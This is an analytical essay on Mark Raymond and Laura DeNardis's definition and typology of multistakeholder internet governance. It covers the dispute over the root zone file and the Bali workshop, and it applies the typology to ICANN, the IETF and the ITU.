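# Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis on multistakeholder internet governance

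## The dispute over who runs the internet, and how the two authors entered it

Multistakeholderism is a way of governing in which different kinds of participants, such as states, companies and civil society groups, share authority over a public issue. The word is used in health, finance and environmental policy, but it is most common in debates about the internet, where governments, companies and engineers have used it for about twenty years to describe and defend the arrangements that keep the network working. Between 2013 and 2015, the political scientist Mark Raymond and the internet governance scholar Laura DeNardis examined what the word covers. They found that much of internet governance is not multistakeholder at all, and that the bodies that do qualify differ considerably. They proposed a definition and a typology that sorts governing bodies by who takes part and how the participants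 share authority. They were writing during a diplomatic dispute over the internet's central records, which explains much of what they chose to criticize.

### The institutions

The internet has no single manager. Private networks connect to one another by contract, and companies do most of the daily work. A few tasks need central coordination because every domain name and internet address must be unique. In the early years, one man, Jon Postel, kept the central records. Since 1998, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, has kept them. This record-keeping is called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, and covers domain names, addresses and the numbers that technical protocols use.

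The most contested of these records is the root zone file, the definitive list of the servers for top-level domains such as .com and .uk. Until 2016, ICANN needed authorization from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the United States Commerce Department, for each change to the file. ICANN also performed the IANA functions under a contract with the NTIA.

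The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes core internet standards. It has no formal membership, anyone may take part as an individual, and it makes decisions by rough consensus without formal votes. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began in 1865 as a telegraph union and is now a United Nations agency. Companies can join it, but only its member states can adopt its treaties. Governments unhappy with ICANN have often proposed the ITU as a replacement.

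In practice the NTIA's part was small. Janis Karklins, a Latvian diplomat who had chaired the committee through which governments advise ICANN, described it at an Internet Governance Forum workshop, *Developing a Strategic Vision for Internet Governance* (2013), as a check that ICANN had followed the proper process. Yet even a justified change to the file could not go ahead without that check, and the file includes other countries' national domains. In *Reimagining the Internet* (2013), Raymond and Gordon Smith, a former Canadian deputy foreign minister, described the resulting worry that one government could make decisions on its own that affected every internet user and every other state. They doubted that this was why Russia and China wanted a different system, but thought it at least gave critics a powerful rhetorical weapon.

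### From Geneva to Dubai

The dispute became a major diplomatic issue at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the United Nations held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments could not agree in Geneva on who should govern the internet, so they asked Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, to set up a working group. They had kept most other people out of the meetings. In *Use [and Abuse] of Multistakeholderism in the Internet*, Avri Doria, a researcher who later sat on the working group, cites an account that civil society could attend early sessions only for the first and last five minutes.

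The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, business and civil society. It defined internet governance as "the development and application by Governments, the private sector and civil society" of the common rules, procedures and programmes that shape the internet, with each group acting "in their respective roles". The last phrase hid a disagreement about what those roles were. Governments had already listed them in Geneva, claiming policy authority as a sovereign right of states. According to Doria, the working group never managed to reopen the list, and governments have quoted it ever since.

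The group was blunter about the root zone file, listing "unilateral control by the United States Government" among its priority issues and holding that no single government should be pre-eminent. It could not agree on a remedy and offered four options, ranging from a UN council that would take over the Commerce Department's functions to no new oversight body. CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report* noted at the time that the United States had just announced that it did not intend to give up control of the file. The impasse led to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that discusses policy but makes no decisions. It first met in Athens in 2006.

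DeNardis and Raymond (2013), in *Thinking Clearly about Multistakeholder Internet Governance*, complained that the working group was itself hardly multistakeholder. They wrote that most members were high-level government officials, many of them from countries with repressive internet policies. The United States had stayed out, and large corporate users, infrastructure companies and the leading standards and administrative bodies were not represented.

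The group's own membership list supports only part of this. Judging by job titles, about 18 of the 40 members were officials. The vice-chairman of ICANN's board was a member, as were the head of the Latin American address registry and the managing director of the Indian internet company Sify. But the list shows nobody with an IETF title and nobody from the big American internet companies. The group's chairman, Nitin Desai, remembered it more warmly, calling it "an experiment that worked" in the preface to *Reforming Internet Governance*, a collection of essays by its members.

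In December 2012 the argument moved to the ITU, whose member states met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty. A coalition led by Russia and China pushed through a new text with resolutions affirming a larger role for states in internet governance. Raymond and Smith report that 89 states signed and 55 announced that they would not, which left roughly 50 undecided. Brazil, South Korea and Mexico sided with the new text, while India and Kenya joined the United States, Britain and Canada in refusing it. The ITU traditionally decides by consensus, and the talks broke down partly because an apparently informal poll was later treated as an official vote. The split also created a legal problem, since a state bound only by the old treaty and a state bound only by the new one would have no treaty between them.

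In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The surveillance did not depend on the root zone file, but it made American stewardship of anything on the internet harder to defend. In September, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, attacked the state of internet governance before the UN General Assembly. On 9 October she met ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé. According to the internet governance scholars Mueller and Wagner, she then announced that Brazil would host an international summit the following April. Less than two weeks after the meeting, internet governance professionals gathered in Bali.

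### The authors and their texts

Raymond came from international relations. His doctorate at the University of Toronto was about the rules states follow when they make other rules. In August 2012, a few months before Dubai, he joined the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. He told the Bali audience that he had no technical background and was new to the subject. DeNardis had two engineering degrees and a doctorate in science and technology studies. She was a professor at American University in Washington and a senior fellow at CIGI. Her book *Protocol Politics* (2009) had argued that technical standards are political decisions, and *The Global War for Internet Governance* was about to be published.

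The criticism of the word "multistakeholder" starts in Raymond and Smith's paper of July 2013, the first in a CIGI series. They urged care with the word for three reasons. First, private bodies help govern many things besides the internet, including global finance and the laws of war, so the internet is less special than its defenders suppose. Second, having several kinds of participants does not guarantee good governance, as the 2008 financial crisis had shown. Third, readers learn very little about a particular body from the word, because it applies both to ICANN, which has a board and chief executive, and to the loosely organized IETF.

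DeNardis and Raymond presented the fuller argument on 21 October 2013 at the Bali symposium of GigaNet, an academic network. They divided internet governance into six areas and 44 tasks and named the main institution responsible for each task. Many of the tasks fell mainly to companies and private non-profits. They concluded that several crucial functions were perhaps closer to industry self-regulation than to genuine multistakeholderism. The paper also contained a first version of the typology.

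A revised version, with the names in the opposite order, became Raymond and DeNardis (2015), *Multistakeholderism*. The journal *International Theory* published it online on 22 May 2015 and in print that November. By then Raymond had moved to the University of Oklahoma. The article was modeled on John Ruggie's 1992 analysis of multilateralism, meaning governance by states alone, as formal equals.

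### The Bali workshop

The day after the GigaNet paper, both authors sat on a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, a meeting that existed to practise the multistakeholder model. DeNardis told the room that she would challenge the model, and raised five criticisms of what she called the "multi-stakeholder mantra".

Her main criticism was that people had begun to treat multistakeholderism as a value in itself. For DeNardis it was one possible means to ends such as human rights, innovation, and a stable and secure network. Her next criticism, which follows from this, was that no single model suits every task. She gave the example of interconnection, the private agreements by which network operators exchange traffic. She argued that private contracts do this quickly and efficiently, and that involving governments might create another point for surveillance or censorship. According to the GigaNet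 paper, treaties on intellectual property might properly belong to states, while the management of names and addresses seemed a good candidate for multistakeholder governance because it needs central control and everyone depends on it.

Her remaining criticisms concerned how people use the word. It serves as a proxy for political struggles that may have nothing to do with the internet. The GigaNet paper cites repressive governments that promote a formal, top-down version to gain power over new areas, and established companies that invoke the model to keep newcomers out. DeNardis said that scholars, herself included, apply the word to discussions about governance when they should be looking at who does the governing. They also look too often at ICANN, whose work is easy to see, and neglect less transparent bodies.

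The claim that multistakeholderism is only a means is easier to accept than to apply, because applying it requires a way to tell which arrangement best serves which end. DeNardis and Raymond admitted that the tools for this did not yet exist. DeNardis made a plausible argument about incentives in interconnection, but neither she nor Raymond compared the results of private and shared arrangements for the same task.

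Raymond's remarks at the workshop were more analytical. He wanted to compare bodies by the classes of actors in them and the authority relations among those actors. He also wanted to look beyond the internet, for instance at securities regulation. Returning to Dubai, he said that negotiations over rules tend to break down when the parties disagree about how to make rules. In this case, he said, states with differing views of procedure faced engineers used to egalitarian working methods and companies used to boards and contracts.

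A questioner from ARIN, the North American address registry, then asked whether "multistakeholder" referred only to who takes part or also implied due process and transparency. Raymond preferred a "very spare definition", with two or more classes of actors, and wanted to leave the ethical questions for later. DeNardis added that people should be able to take part and be heard, records should be public, and the results should be open for anyone to use, as IETF standards are. The two answers are compatible, but a body could satisfy Raymond's definition and meet none of DeNardis's conditions.

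### Decentralization, democracy and privatization

Karklins, on the same panel, defended the multistakeholder model by arguing that the internet is a decentralized system, built to keep working in difficult circumstances, and should be governed in a decentralized way too. He saw the alternative as centralized control by one group, governments. The analogy is loose, because domain names need a single authoritative root however decentralized the rest of the network may be, and the dispute was about that root. Later in the session Karklins said that governments, engineers or businesses could each run individual pieces of the system, so long as the whole was multistakeholder. That is close to DeNardis's position, and they differ largely over what to call the whole.

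Doria poses a harder problem for Raymond and DeNardis. Doria sees multistakeholder governance as a form of participatory democracy. A government represents a person only as a citizen of one state, but that person is also a parent, a consumer, an employee and an internet user, with interests that cross borders. Since no government can speak for all of these interests, full representation requires other groups to take part in decisions on an equal footing. If this is right, excluding people wrongs them even when the network runs perfectly, and participation cannot be merely a means to stability or innovation.

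One objection is that nobody elected the advocacy groups. Doria answers that the process represents people's interests rather than the people themselves. This partly answers the objection, but it leaves open who decides which interests are represented, and Doria concedes that no organization has yet overcome the inequalities of money and power among participants. DeNardis and Raymond also take the democratic concern seriously, and ask whether there might be better ways to realize democratic values in particular areas. So the disagreement is over whether participation has value apart from what it achieves, which no study of effectiveness could settle.

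Michael Gurstein, editor of the *Journal of Community Informatics*, criticized multistakeholderism from the other side. In Bali he asked from the audience whether it was a substitute for democracy. Raymond replied that representation and participation matter in both, but that nobody should confuse the two. Gurstein gave his own answer in an editorial, *The Multistakeholder Model, Neo-liberalism and Global (Internet) Governance*, written after the United States had begun to promote the model for decisions well beyond technical management. He called the model a "privatization" of governance. He argued that each participant pursues its own stake and nobody has the job of representing the public interest, which is supposed to emerge by itself, as in a free-market theory of the economy. Under such a model, he argued, companies like Google and Amazon would help decide how they should be taxed.

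Gurstein's strongest argument is that no one is responsible for protecting the public interest. When an audience member pressed DeNardis on a similar point, she offered transparency as the safeguard, with records published so that policymakers and civil society can see what is going on. That gives some protection, but it gives no one a duty to act. Gurstein's account of motives is weaker. He claims that the overall intention is to remove government altogether if possible, but he relies mainly on American policy statements and an Aspen Institute report, and doesn't examine any decision made by a multistakeholder body. Gurstein, Raymond and DeNardis agree that private power is larger than the talk of shared governance suggests. They disagree about what to do about it, since DeNardis was content to leave some functions in private hands.

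People were still arguing over the term "multistakeholderism" a decade later. The Internet Governance Project's *The Debate Over Multistakeholderism* (2024) repeats the charge that it never described a model of governance and was always a "compromised Public Relations concept". The piece argues against the cyber-policy writer Alexander Klimburg, who defends multistakeholderism as the principle that gives internet governance its legitimacy. Raymond and DeNardis had considered whether the term was just a buzzword, but thought it too early to give up on the concept. The bodies that claimed the label varied widely, which suggested to them that there were several types of multistakeholderism that should be classified.

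## How to decide whether a body is multistakeholder, and of which kind

Raymond and DeNardis keep the word "multistakeholder" but set conditions for using it. At least two classes of actors must take part in a "common governance enterprise" on issues they regard as public. The actors must share authority, an arrangement called polyarchic, and procedural rules must establish who holds which part of it. Raymond and DeNardis did not write this out as a procedure, but their definition and the accompanying table can be restated as five steps.

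### Step 1: Does the body govern a public issue?

Raymond and DeNardis define governance as "the coordinated, polycentric management of issues purposefully directed toward particular outcomes", a definition that the political scientist David Welch developed with a graduate seminar. It leaves open who does the managing and how. They found James Rosenau's better-known definition less useful here because it covers systems of rule from the family to the international organization, so it gives little help in deciding what doesn't count as governance.

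Raymond and DeNardis count an issue as public if the actors involved treat it as a shared concern, because people disagree about where to draw the line between public and private. Companies can govern public issues, but an arrangement that mainly concerns the actors' private conduct is not multistakeholder.

The definition is hard to apply when people disagree about whether an issue is public. Network operators may regard their traffic-exchange contracts as private business, while users who lose a connection because of a contract dispute may disagree. If only the signatories count as "involved", a closed group could escape the definition by calling its affairs private. Raymond and DeNardis give no rule for settling such cases.

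Step 1 also separates governing from talking about governance, as DeNardis had urged in Bali. Carnegie Council's *Multi-Stakeholder Governance Seeks to Dislodge Multilateralism*, a commentary on World Economic Forum proposals, likewise warns that using "multistakeholder" loosely blurs sharp differences between consultation and governance.

The answer also depends on how much one examines at once. Internet governance as a whole involves all four classes of actors, but interconnection alone involves only firms. Raymond and DeNardis considered treating internet governance as a single case, which is close to what Karklins defended in Bali, but decided against it because it would hide the differences between bodies.

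### Step 2: Which classes of actors take part?

To be multistakeholder, a body needs participants from at least two of four classes: states, intergovernmental organizations (IGOs) such as the ITU, firms, and civil society. Civil society includes NGOs, social movements, loose networks and individuals acting privately.

Raymond and DeNardis concede that one could divide the classes further. Independent regulators such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission often deal directly with their foreign counterparts, and might count separately from their governments. Firms could be listed or privately held, national or transnational. They left the classes whole to keep the typology manageable. A fifth class would raise the number of possible combinations from 11 to 26.

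Counting IGOs as a separate class was more contentious. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal leave them out of their "governance triangle", which has corners for states, firms and NGOs. They see IGOs mainly as a way for states to compete and pursue common interests. An IGO that depends on its members for survival may be unwilling to oppose them, and it may develop bureaucratic habits that divert it from its mission.

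Raymond and DeNardis reply that IGOs often act with considerable independence, and that many have the expertise and operational capacity that Abbott and Snidal themselves look for in a standard-setter. Other actors also share the alleged defects. Firms answer to shareholders, democracies to citizens and NGOs to members, and all of them can lose sight of their purpose.

The comparison with shareholders is weak because shareholders are not a class in the typology, while the member states of an IGO are. A body made up only of states and the secretariat they created could therefore qualify as multistakeholder. Raymond and DeNardis recognize that people do not usually think of such bodies this way, but they suggest the label for some in which the organization is independent of its members in practice. They name the European Union and the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures as candidates.

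Raymond and DeNardis deliberately set a low threshold of two classes. The prefix "multi" can mean two or more, or three or more, and there is no separate literature on "bi-stakeholder" governance. NGOs that negotiate with companies may well consider their work multistakeholder, and Raymond and DeNardis did not want to rule them out in advance. They call the choice tentative. A threshold of three would leave only five combinations of classes. It would also exclude arrangements between a ministry and the industry it regulates, which few people have in mind when they praise multistakeholder governance.

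A body with several independent decision-makers is multistakeholder only if they come from more than one class of actor. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, writing about metropolitan areas in 1961, called a system polycentric if it had many centres of decision-making that were formally independent of one another. A treaty among states and an industry association both fit that description, but each involves only one class of actor. Raymond and DeNardis find it hard to imagine a multistakeholder arrangement that is not polycentric. The different classes may work inside one dominant organization, as at ICANN, or across a set of overlapping regimes, as in Joseph Nye's account of cyberspace.

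### Step 3: What do the procedural rules allow?

The next step is to read the body's rules on who may become a member, who may vote, and how participants must treat one another's proposals and interpretations. Interpretation matters because voting on a rule gives participants less influence if someone else decides what the rule means.

Raymond and DeNardis hold that these rules produce authority relations, so a body that changes its rules may need a new classification. Two bodies of the same type may still have somewhat different rules. Anyone who wants to make a body more multistakeholder has to change its rules, not just invite more guests to its meetings. Agreement on procedure also matters before a body exists, as Raymond had said of Dubai. He and DeNardis count five rival views of legitimate procedure in internet governance alone.

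The weakness of this step is that it captures only formal power. Some engineers at the IETF carry more weight than others because of their expertise or reputation, but Raymond and DeNardis disregard this influence because no rule grants it. The political scientist Jeanette Hofmann describes a harder case in *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (2020). ICANN's staff advise the board on policies that the community has developed, and she calls them "a very influential but informal filter" between the two. Someone who read only the bylaws could easily overlook them. DeNardis and Raymond noted in their 2013 paper that many functions were multistakeholder in form but not in substance, a remark they dropped in 2015.

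### Step 4: Which authority relations do the rules create?

In a hierarchy, one party has the right to command and the others have a duty to obey. In a polyarchy, a term Raymond and DeNardis take from the political scientist Robert Dahl, several actors hold authority. A polyarchy is heterogeneous if the actors have different formal powers, like the branches of a government, and homogeneous if their powers are similar, like those of citizens with one vote each. In anarchy, no actor has authority over another.

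These are ideal types, and actual bodies mix them. Raymond and DeNardis also regard the types as different in kind, whereas the political scientist David Lake had suggested treating hierarchy as a matter of degree. They object that a single scale would hide how two bodies can work quite differently even when authority is about as unevenly distributed in one as in the other.

Only the two kinds of polyarchy are compatible with multistakeholderism. Hierarchy is excluded because participants who can only obey have no part in making, interpreting or applying the rules, so they are being governed even if they attend the meetings.

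The argument against anarchy is that participants cannot govern anything together unless they already accept some rules about what their enterprise covers, who may take part, on what terms, and how to handle disputes. Once they accept those rules as authoritative, authority exists, even if everyone has an equal share of it. Raymond and DeNardis think scholars have too often mistaken equally shared authority for the absence of authority.

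### Step 5: Where does the body go in the table?

The last step combines the answers. A body can include all four classes (one way), three of them (four ways) or two of them (six ways). Each of these 11 combinations can go with either kind of polyarchy, which makes 22 forms. The table also gives the count from the 2013 paper, which included hierarchy as a third possibility.

| Classes taking part | Combinations | Number | Forms in 2015 | Forms in 2013 |
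|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | States, IGOs, firms and civil society | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Three | States, IGOs, firms; states, IGOs, civil society; states, firms, civil society; IGOs, firms, civil society | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Two | States, IGOs; states, firms; states, civil society; IGOs, firms; IGOs, civil society; firms, civil society | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | | 11 | 22 | 33 |

ICANN, for example, has participants from all four classes of actor with different powers, so it is a heterogeneous polyarchy in the top row of the table. The IETF is a homogeneous polyarchy of states, firms and civil society. A purely multilateral body is not in the table because it has only one class of actor, although the relations among its member states closely resemble homogeneous polyarchy. Four of the 11 combinations contain no states.

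### A thinner definition than Ruggie's

The threshold of two classes resembles Robert Keohane's definition of multilateralism as the coordination of national policies among three or more states. Ruggie had rejected that definition in *Multilateralism*, pointing out that Nazi Germany's trade system would qualify. Under a scheme that Hjalmar Schacht devised after 1934, Germany negotiated the goods, quantities and prices separately with each trading partner. It often bought more than it sold, and then required its partners to spend what it owed them on investments in Germany or overpriced German goods.

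The scheme covered far more than three states, but each deal applied only to one partner and one set of products. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade pact, also negotiated many tariff cuts in pairs, but they had to extend each cut to all the other members. Ruggie therefore considers an arrangement multilateral when states coordinate by "generalized" principles, which apply to a whole class of actions whatever the parties' particular interests.

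Ruggie's first corollary is that members treat the matter as indivisible, as when states in a collective security system regard an attack on one as an attack on all. His second is that members expect the benefits to even out roughly over time and do not demand an equal return for every concession. He considered this a highly demanding form of cooperation and expected it to be less common than the alternatives.

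Raymond and DeNardis found Ruggie's argument persuasive but began with a thin definition. Ruggie could say what multilateral relations had in common because multilateralism has a fixed class of participants and a fixed principle of formal equality. The bodies that people called multistakeholder varied much more. A thick definition would have assumed that these bodies shared a distinctive kind of relation, and Raymond and DeNardis wanted to find out whether they did.

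Raymond and DeNardis's definition sets a condition on how the participants relate to one another, because it requires polyarchy. But it has no counterpart to Ruggie's general principles. If a ministry and a few companies shared authority over a public issue and struck a series of bargains that suited themselves, they would satisfy the definition, much as Schacht's system satisfied Keohane's. This follows from the choice Raymond defended in Bali, to settle what counts as multistakeholder first and leave the ethical questions for later.

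### From 33 forms to 22

In the Bali paper, DeNardis and Raymond excluded anarchy but kept hierarchy, which gave them 33 forms. Their example of the hierarchical kind was the ITU, where companies can join but only states vote on treaties. In 2015 they decided that hierarchy was incompatible with multistakeholderism, so the ITU was not multistakeholder. However, they still introduced their five main cases, including the ITU, as a selection of cases of multistakeholder governance.

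In their later article, Raymond and DeNardis also tightened the test for participation by dropping a clause from their 2013 paper. Under that clause, a class of actors counted even if it was involved only indirectly, by regulating a function or constraining it technologically. Almost any private activity subject to national law could have passed that test, including the interconnection contracts that the 2013 paper described as purely private.

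The main gain of the later version is that "multistakeholder" no longer covers a government-controlled body that admits companies and NGOs without giving them any power. Such a body could qualify under the version with 33 forms, although this was close to the tactic for which Raymond and DeNardis criticized repressive governments.

The drawback is that the line between hierarchy and heterogeneous polyarchy now matters much more. In 2013, putting a body on the wrong side of that line would have placed it in the wrong column, but since 2015 the same mistake changes whether it counts as multistakeholder at all. Yet Raymond and DeNardis do not say how much inequality makes a body hierarchical. They call the ITU "primarily hierarchical" while granting that parts of its standards work come close to heterogeneous polyarchy.

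The revision also excludes many arrangements that other scholars would count as multistakeholder. Jan Aart Scholte's *Multistakeholderism: Filling the Global Governance Gap?* (2020) divides multistakeholder global governance into "ancillary" and "executive" formats. In the ancillary format, an intergovernmental organization brings outsiders into its work, as the World Health Organization does when it designs disease programmes with private companies. In the executive format, the multistakeholder body makes the decisions itself and answers to no intergovernmental organization. Examples include ICANN and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets rules for sustainable logging.

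Much of the ancillary group would fail the 2015 test, since Scholte describes the non-state actors in it as "appendages" to a state-centred apparatus. Scholte's division is easier to apply because it depends mostly on whom the body answers to, although some bodies, such as the Internet Governance Forum, are formally under the United Nations but largely autonomous in practice. Unlike the 2015 typology, it does not cover how the participants in an executive body divide power among themselves.

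### Is the state system anarchic?

The argument against anarchy also applies to the state system, which International Relations scholars have traditionally called anarchic because no government stands above the states. Raymond and DeNardis think this view mistakenly attributes authority only to actors, when rules can have it too. International law and diplomacy are sets of authoritative rules under which states make and change further rules as formal equals. In their typology, the state system therefore looks more like a homogeneous polyarchy than an anarchy.

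Raymond and DeNardis call these remarks provisional. In 2013 they set the wider implications aside, and even in 2015 the typology relies only on the narrower claim that anarchy does not belong in it. They also qualify the larger claim, noting that for most of history the main actors were empires, whose colonies had no equal say in the rules, so the system contained hierarchy as well. One could add the UN Security Council, where only five states have a veto.

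One objection is that states break international law and nobody can reliably force them to obey it. DeNardis and Raymond had answered part of this in a footnote, which says that people can break any rule, whether it has authority or not. The lack of enforcement is a more serious problem, but the dispute over it is partly about what "anarchy" means. If it only means that there is no world government, the state system can be anarchic and still have authoritative rules. Hedley Bull, one of the classic writers on the subject, called it an "anarchical society" for this reason. Raymond and DeNardis define anarchy more strictly, as the absence of any authority, and hardly any lasting group would be anarchic by that definition. Their more durable point is that a simple choice between hierarchy and anarchy leaves out authority shared among equals.

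### Twenty-two forms, or a buzzword?

The term "multistakeholder" covers 22 forms, so it may seem to apply to almost anything. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, reported that critics found the term too elastic because people applied it to processes that offered little opportunity for meaningful inclusion.

The count of 22 forms proves little by itself. It comes from multiplying two short lists, and Raymond and DeNardis found examples of only five forms, two of them tentative. They expected real cases to cluster in some parts of the table and leave gaps in others. Their definition also excludes private matters, bodies with a single class of actor, and bodies in which one class commands the rest.

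That defends Raymond and DeNardis's definition, but the objection is mainly about how other people use the word. They answer that the word is worth keeping because people are eager both to talk about multistakeholderism and to practise it. They also ask why, if some people use the word for political purposes, those people find such an ill-defined idea useful. Eagerness is weak evidence, since people are eager to use buzzwords too. But the question is a good one, and Hofmann's work offers an answer.

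Hofmann treats multistakeholder governance as a narrative about repairing global politics. In this narrative, it represents people whom intergovernmental talks leave out, extends democratic procedures beyond the nation state, and achieves better results than governments do alone. Hofmann finds little evidence that it does so in practice. Philipp Pattberg and Oscar Widerberg surveyed partnerships for sustainable development and found that most failed to develop new global norms, improve the implementation of existing ones, or substantially increase the participation of marginalized groups. The model has nevertheless become more popular, so Hofmann concludes that its credibility comes from the narrative's coherence and the appeal of its democratic ideals.

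Hofmann (2016), in *Multi-Stakeholderism in Internet Governance*, called multistakeholderism a fiction, meaning that the concept makes a messy reality look coherent and creates expectations that participants then struggle to meet. Hofmann did not mean that multistakeholder arrangements are unreal.

The actor classes in Step 2 are a good example. The UN summit document that established the Internet Governance Forum named governments, business, civil society and intergovernmental organizations, the same four classes that Raymond and DeNardis use. According to Hofmann, civil society and technical groups complained that the UN categories misrepresented them and asked for separate ones, because the categories determined their share of seats on committees and panels. Participants spent much time holding the groups together and negotiating the boundaries between them. The number of classes an analyst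 counts in such a body is therefore partly a result of that work.

The two approaches are mostly compatible. A body's rules show who has the right to decide, whatever people believe about the body, and Hofmann's account helps explain why people value the multistakeholder label. Hofmann cites Raymond and DeNardis's complaint that people treat multistakeholderism as a value in itself. Raymond and DeNardis want to correct this error by matching each task with a suitable form of governance. But Hofmann thinks that politics needs such narratives and that another would replace this one if it faded, so researchers should study its influence and deromanticize it.

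Hofmann gives stronger evidence that maintaining the categories takes work than that the results are poor. The studies of performance mostly concern environmental policy, and Hofmann notes that nobody had yet measured the impact of the Internet Governance Forum.

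## Five organizations classified, and where the classification is doubtful

To see how much of internet governance is multistakeholder, Raymond and DeNardis reused the breakdown of tasks from their Bali paper. Its six areas are names, addresses and other central resources (10 tasks); technical standards (4); access and interconnection (6); cybersecurity (8); the policies of intermediaries such as search engines and social media companies (7); and the use of internet infrastructure to enforce intellectual property rights (8). These add up to 43 tasks. In Bali they had given the total as 44, although their table there also had 43.

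According to the table, ICANN approves new top-level domains, software companies fix security flaws in their products, and national governments decide whether network operators must treat all traffic alike.

### Who does the work

By a rough count of the 2015 table, companies and other private operators have the main responsibility for about half the tasks, and governments or national laws for five. ICANN or its IANA arm appears in seven rows and the IETF in four, so the two bodies that best fit the internet's multistakeholder reputation account for about a quarter of the list. These counts are the basis for the conclusion that internet governance is often closer to industry self-regulation than its defenders say.

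Many of the private tasks involve public policy. When a government asks a search engine or social media company to remove material, the company often has some discretion over whether to comply, and its choice affects what people can say online. Companies also write the privacy terms that users must accept to use a service. Raymond and DeNardis ask what accountability and transparency the public should expect from private bodies that make such decisions.

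But the count depends on how the work is divided. The table lists writing privacy policies, which companies do, separately from regulating privacy, which is left to the law. If the two were merged, the table would show states and companies governing online privacy together. Similarly, private registries answer the queries that turn domain names into addresses, but those that run generic domains such as .com do so under contracts with ICANN. The table is therefore better evidence that companies do much of the work than that nobody else has a say in it. It also leaves out political pressure, as Raymond and DeNardis acknowledge. In 2012, campaigns by citizens and companies helped defeat two online piracy bills in the United States Congress.

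### The choice of cases

Raymond and DeNardis classified five organizations by the rules in force at the time. They chose ICANN and the ITU because the diplomatic dispute was about them, and the IETF as a less controversial comparison. They added the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which sets standards for securities markets, and the UN Global Compact, a voluntary programme for responsible business, to test the belief that multistakeholder governance is unique to the internet. Both were reputed to be multistakeholder.

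Raymond and DeNardis called their selection "small but representative". Five organizations chosen for their prominence or their label are enough to show that multistakeholder bodies vary, but not how common each form is. Two of the five also changed places between the Bali paper and the article, and a third was no longer classified as multistakeholder.

| Organization | Classification in 2013 | Classification in 2015 |
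|---|---|---|
| ICANN | All four classes; heterogeneous polyarchy | The same |
| IETF | States, firms and civil society; homogeneous polyarchy | The same |
| ITU | All four classes; hierarchy, but still multistakeholder | All four classes; hierarchy, so not multistakeholder |
| IOSCO | States, IGOs and firms; homogeneous polyarchy | States, IGOs and firms; mainly heterogeneous polyarchy |
| Global Compact | IGOs, firms and civil society; heterogeneous polyarchy | All four classes; heterogeneous polyarchy |

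### ICANN

ICANN is the easiest of the five to classify, because its rules plainly give different groups different powers. Under an older version of its bylaws, the board had fifteen voting directors. A nominating committee chose eight of them, and stakeholder bodies, such as the one for the regional address registries, chose others. Three supporting organizations dealt with generic domains, country domains and addresses. Four advisory committees represented governments, security specialists, the operators of the root servers, and individual users.

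ICANN's board had to adopt the advice of the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) or justify its refusal in writing. No other part of ICANN had this power over the board. According to the bylaws that CircleID quotes, the two sides then had to try in good faith to find a solution, and if they failed, the board had to give its reasons again in its final decision. Governments could therefore require the board to respond to their advice but not to follow it. ICANN noted in a later review of its accountability that the duty to respond applied to any advice from the committee, even if governments were to adopt it by majority vote. In practice the committee worked by consensus.

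ICANN keeps its classification in the table despite its later rule changes. Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* reports that the board now needs a 60 percent vote to reject advice that governments have adopted without formal objection. This makes the Governmental Advisory Committee's position more distinctive, but other groups still have powers of their own. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, as amended in 2023, divide the council for generic domains into two voting houses. The companies that run and sell domain names dominate a house of seven, and commercial and non-commercial users have equal numbers in a house of thirteen. Each house nominates one director, and governments have no vote in either.

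It is less clear which classes of actor take part in ICANN. Raymond and DeNardis put it in the row for all four classes, but their text names only corporations, civil society and governments as participants. Intergovernmental organizations such as the OECD and the ITU attend ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee as observers. If observers don't count, ICANN belongs in the same row as the IETF, though still in the heterogeneous column.

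The role of the United States government also complicates ICANN's classification. Raymond and DeNardis treat the NTIA's authorization of changes to the root zone file as a separate task, performed by one state alone, so they leave the NTIA's veto out of ICANN's classification. Including it would have made power in ICANN look much more unevenly distributed, though it would not have made ICANN a hierarchy, since the NTIA did not control the rest of ICANN's work.

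### The IETF

At the IETF, people develop standards on open mailing lists and at several meetings a year. They decide by "rough consensus and running code", as the engineer David Clark put it in 1992. No rule gives one participant more authority than another, so Raymond and DeNardis classify the IETF as a homogeneous polyarchy.

Its classes of actors are much less clear because everyone takes part as an individual. Raymond and DeNardis count states, firms and civil society because most participants have employers. The employers are usually large technology companies whose products depend on the standards, sometimes governments, and less often universities or NGOs.

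Raymond and DeNardis use the IETF's rules to decide who has authority, but not to decide who is taking part. Under those rules, people take part as individuals, and the typology places individuals acting privately in civil society. By the rules alone, the IETF would therefore have only one class of actor and would not be multistakeholder. Raymond and DeNardis count employers as participants too, but leave out any influence those employers have over the outcome. Either approach would be defensible by itself, but combining them makes the IETF's participants look both diverse and equal in authority.

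The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages, fits the same category more easily. Its members are mostly organizations, including companies, NGOs and government offices, and each has one representative on an advisory committee.

### The ITU

The ITU had 193 member states in 2015. Other organizations could pay an annual fee to become "sector members", which gave them access to its studies and a place in the groups that draft technical standards. They could not vote on its constitution or treaties, and states also had the final say on many of the standards. Governments could include companies in their delegations to treaty talks but did not have to. Raymond and DeNardis therefore classify the ITU as primarily hierarchical.

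Raymond and DeNardis contradict themselves about who could join the ITU. They first include NGOs among the possible sector members, then say a paragraph later that membership was not open to "NGOs or other civil society actors". Their table puts the ITU in the row for all four classes, and the Bali paper also said that NGOs could join. The mistake does not affect the verdict, because they exclude any hierarchy, whatever its membership, but it weakens their additional argument that the absence of civil society sets the ITU apart from most multistakeholder bodies.

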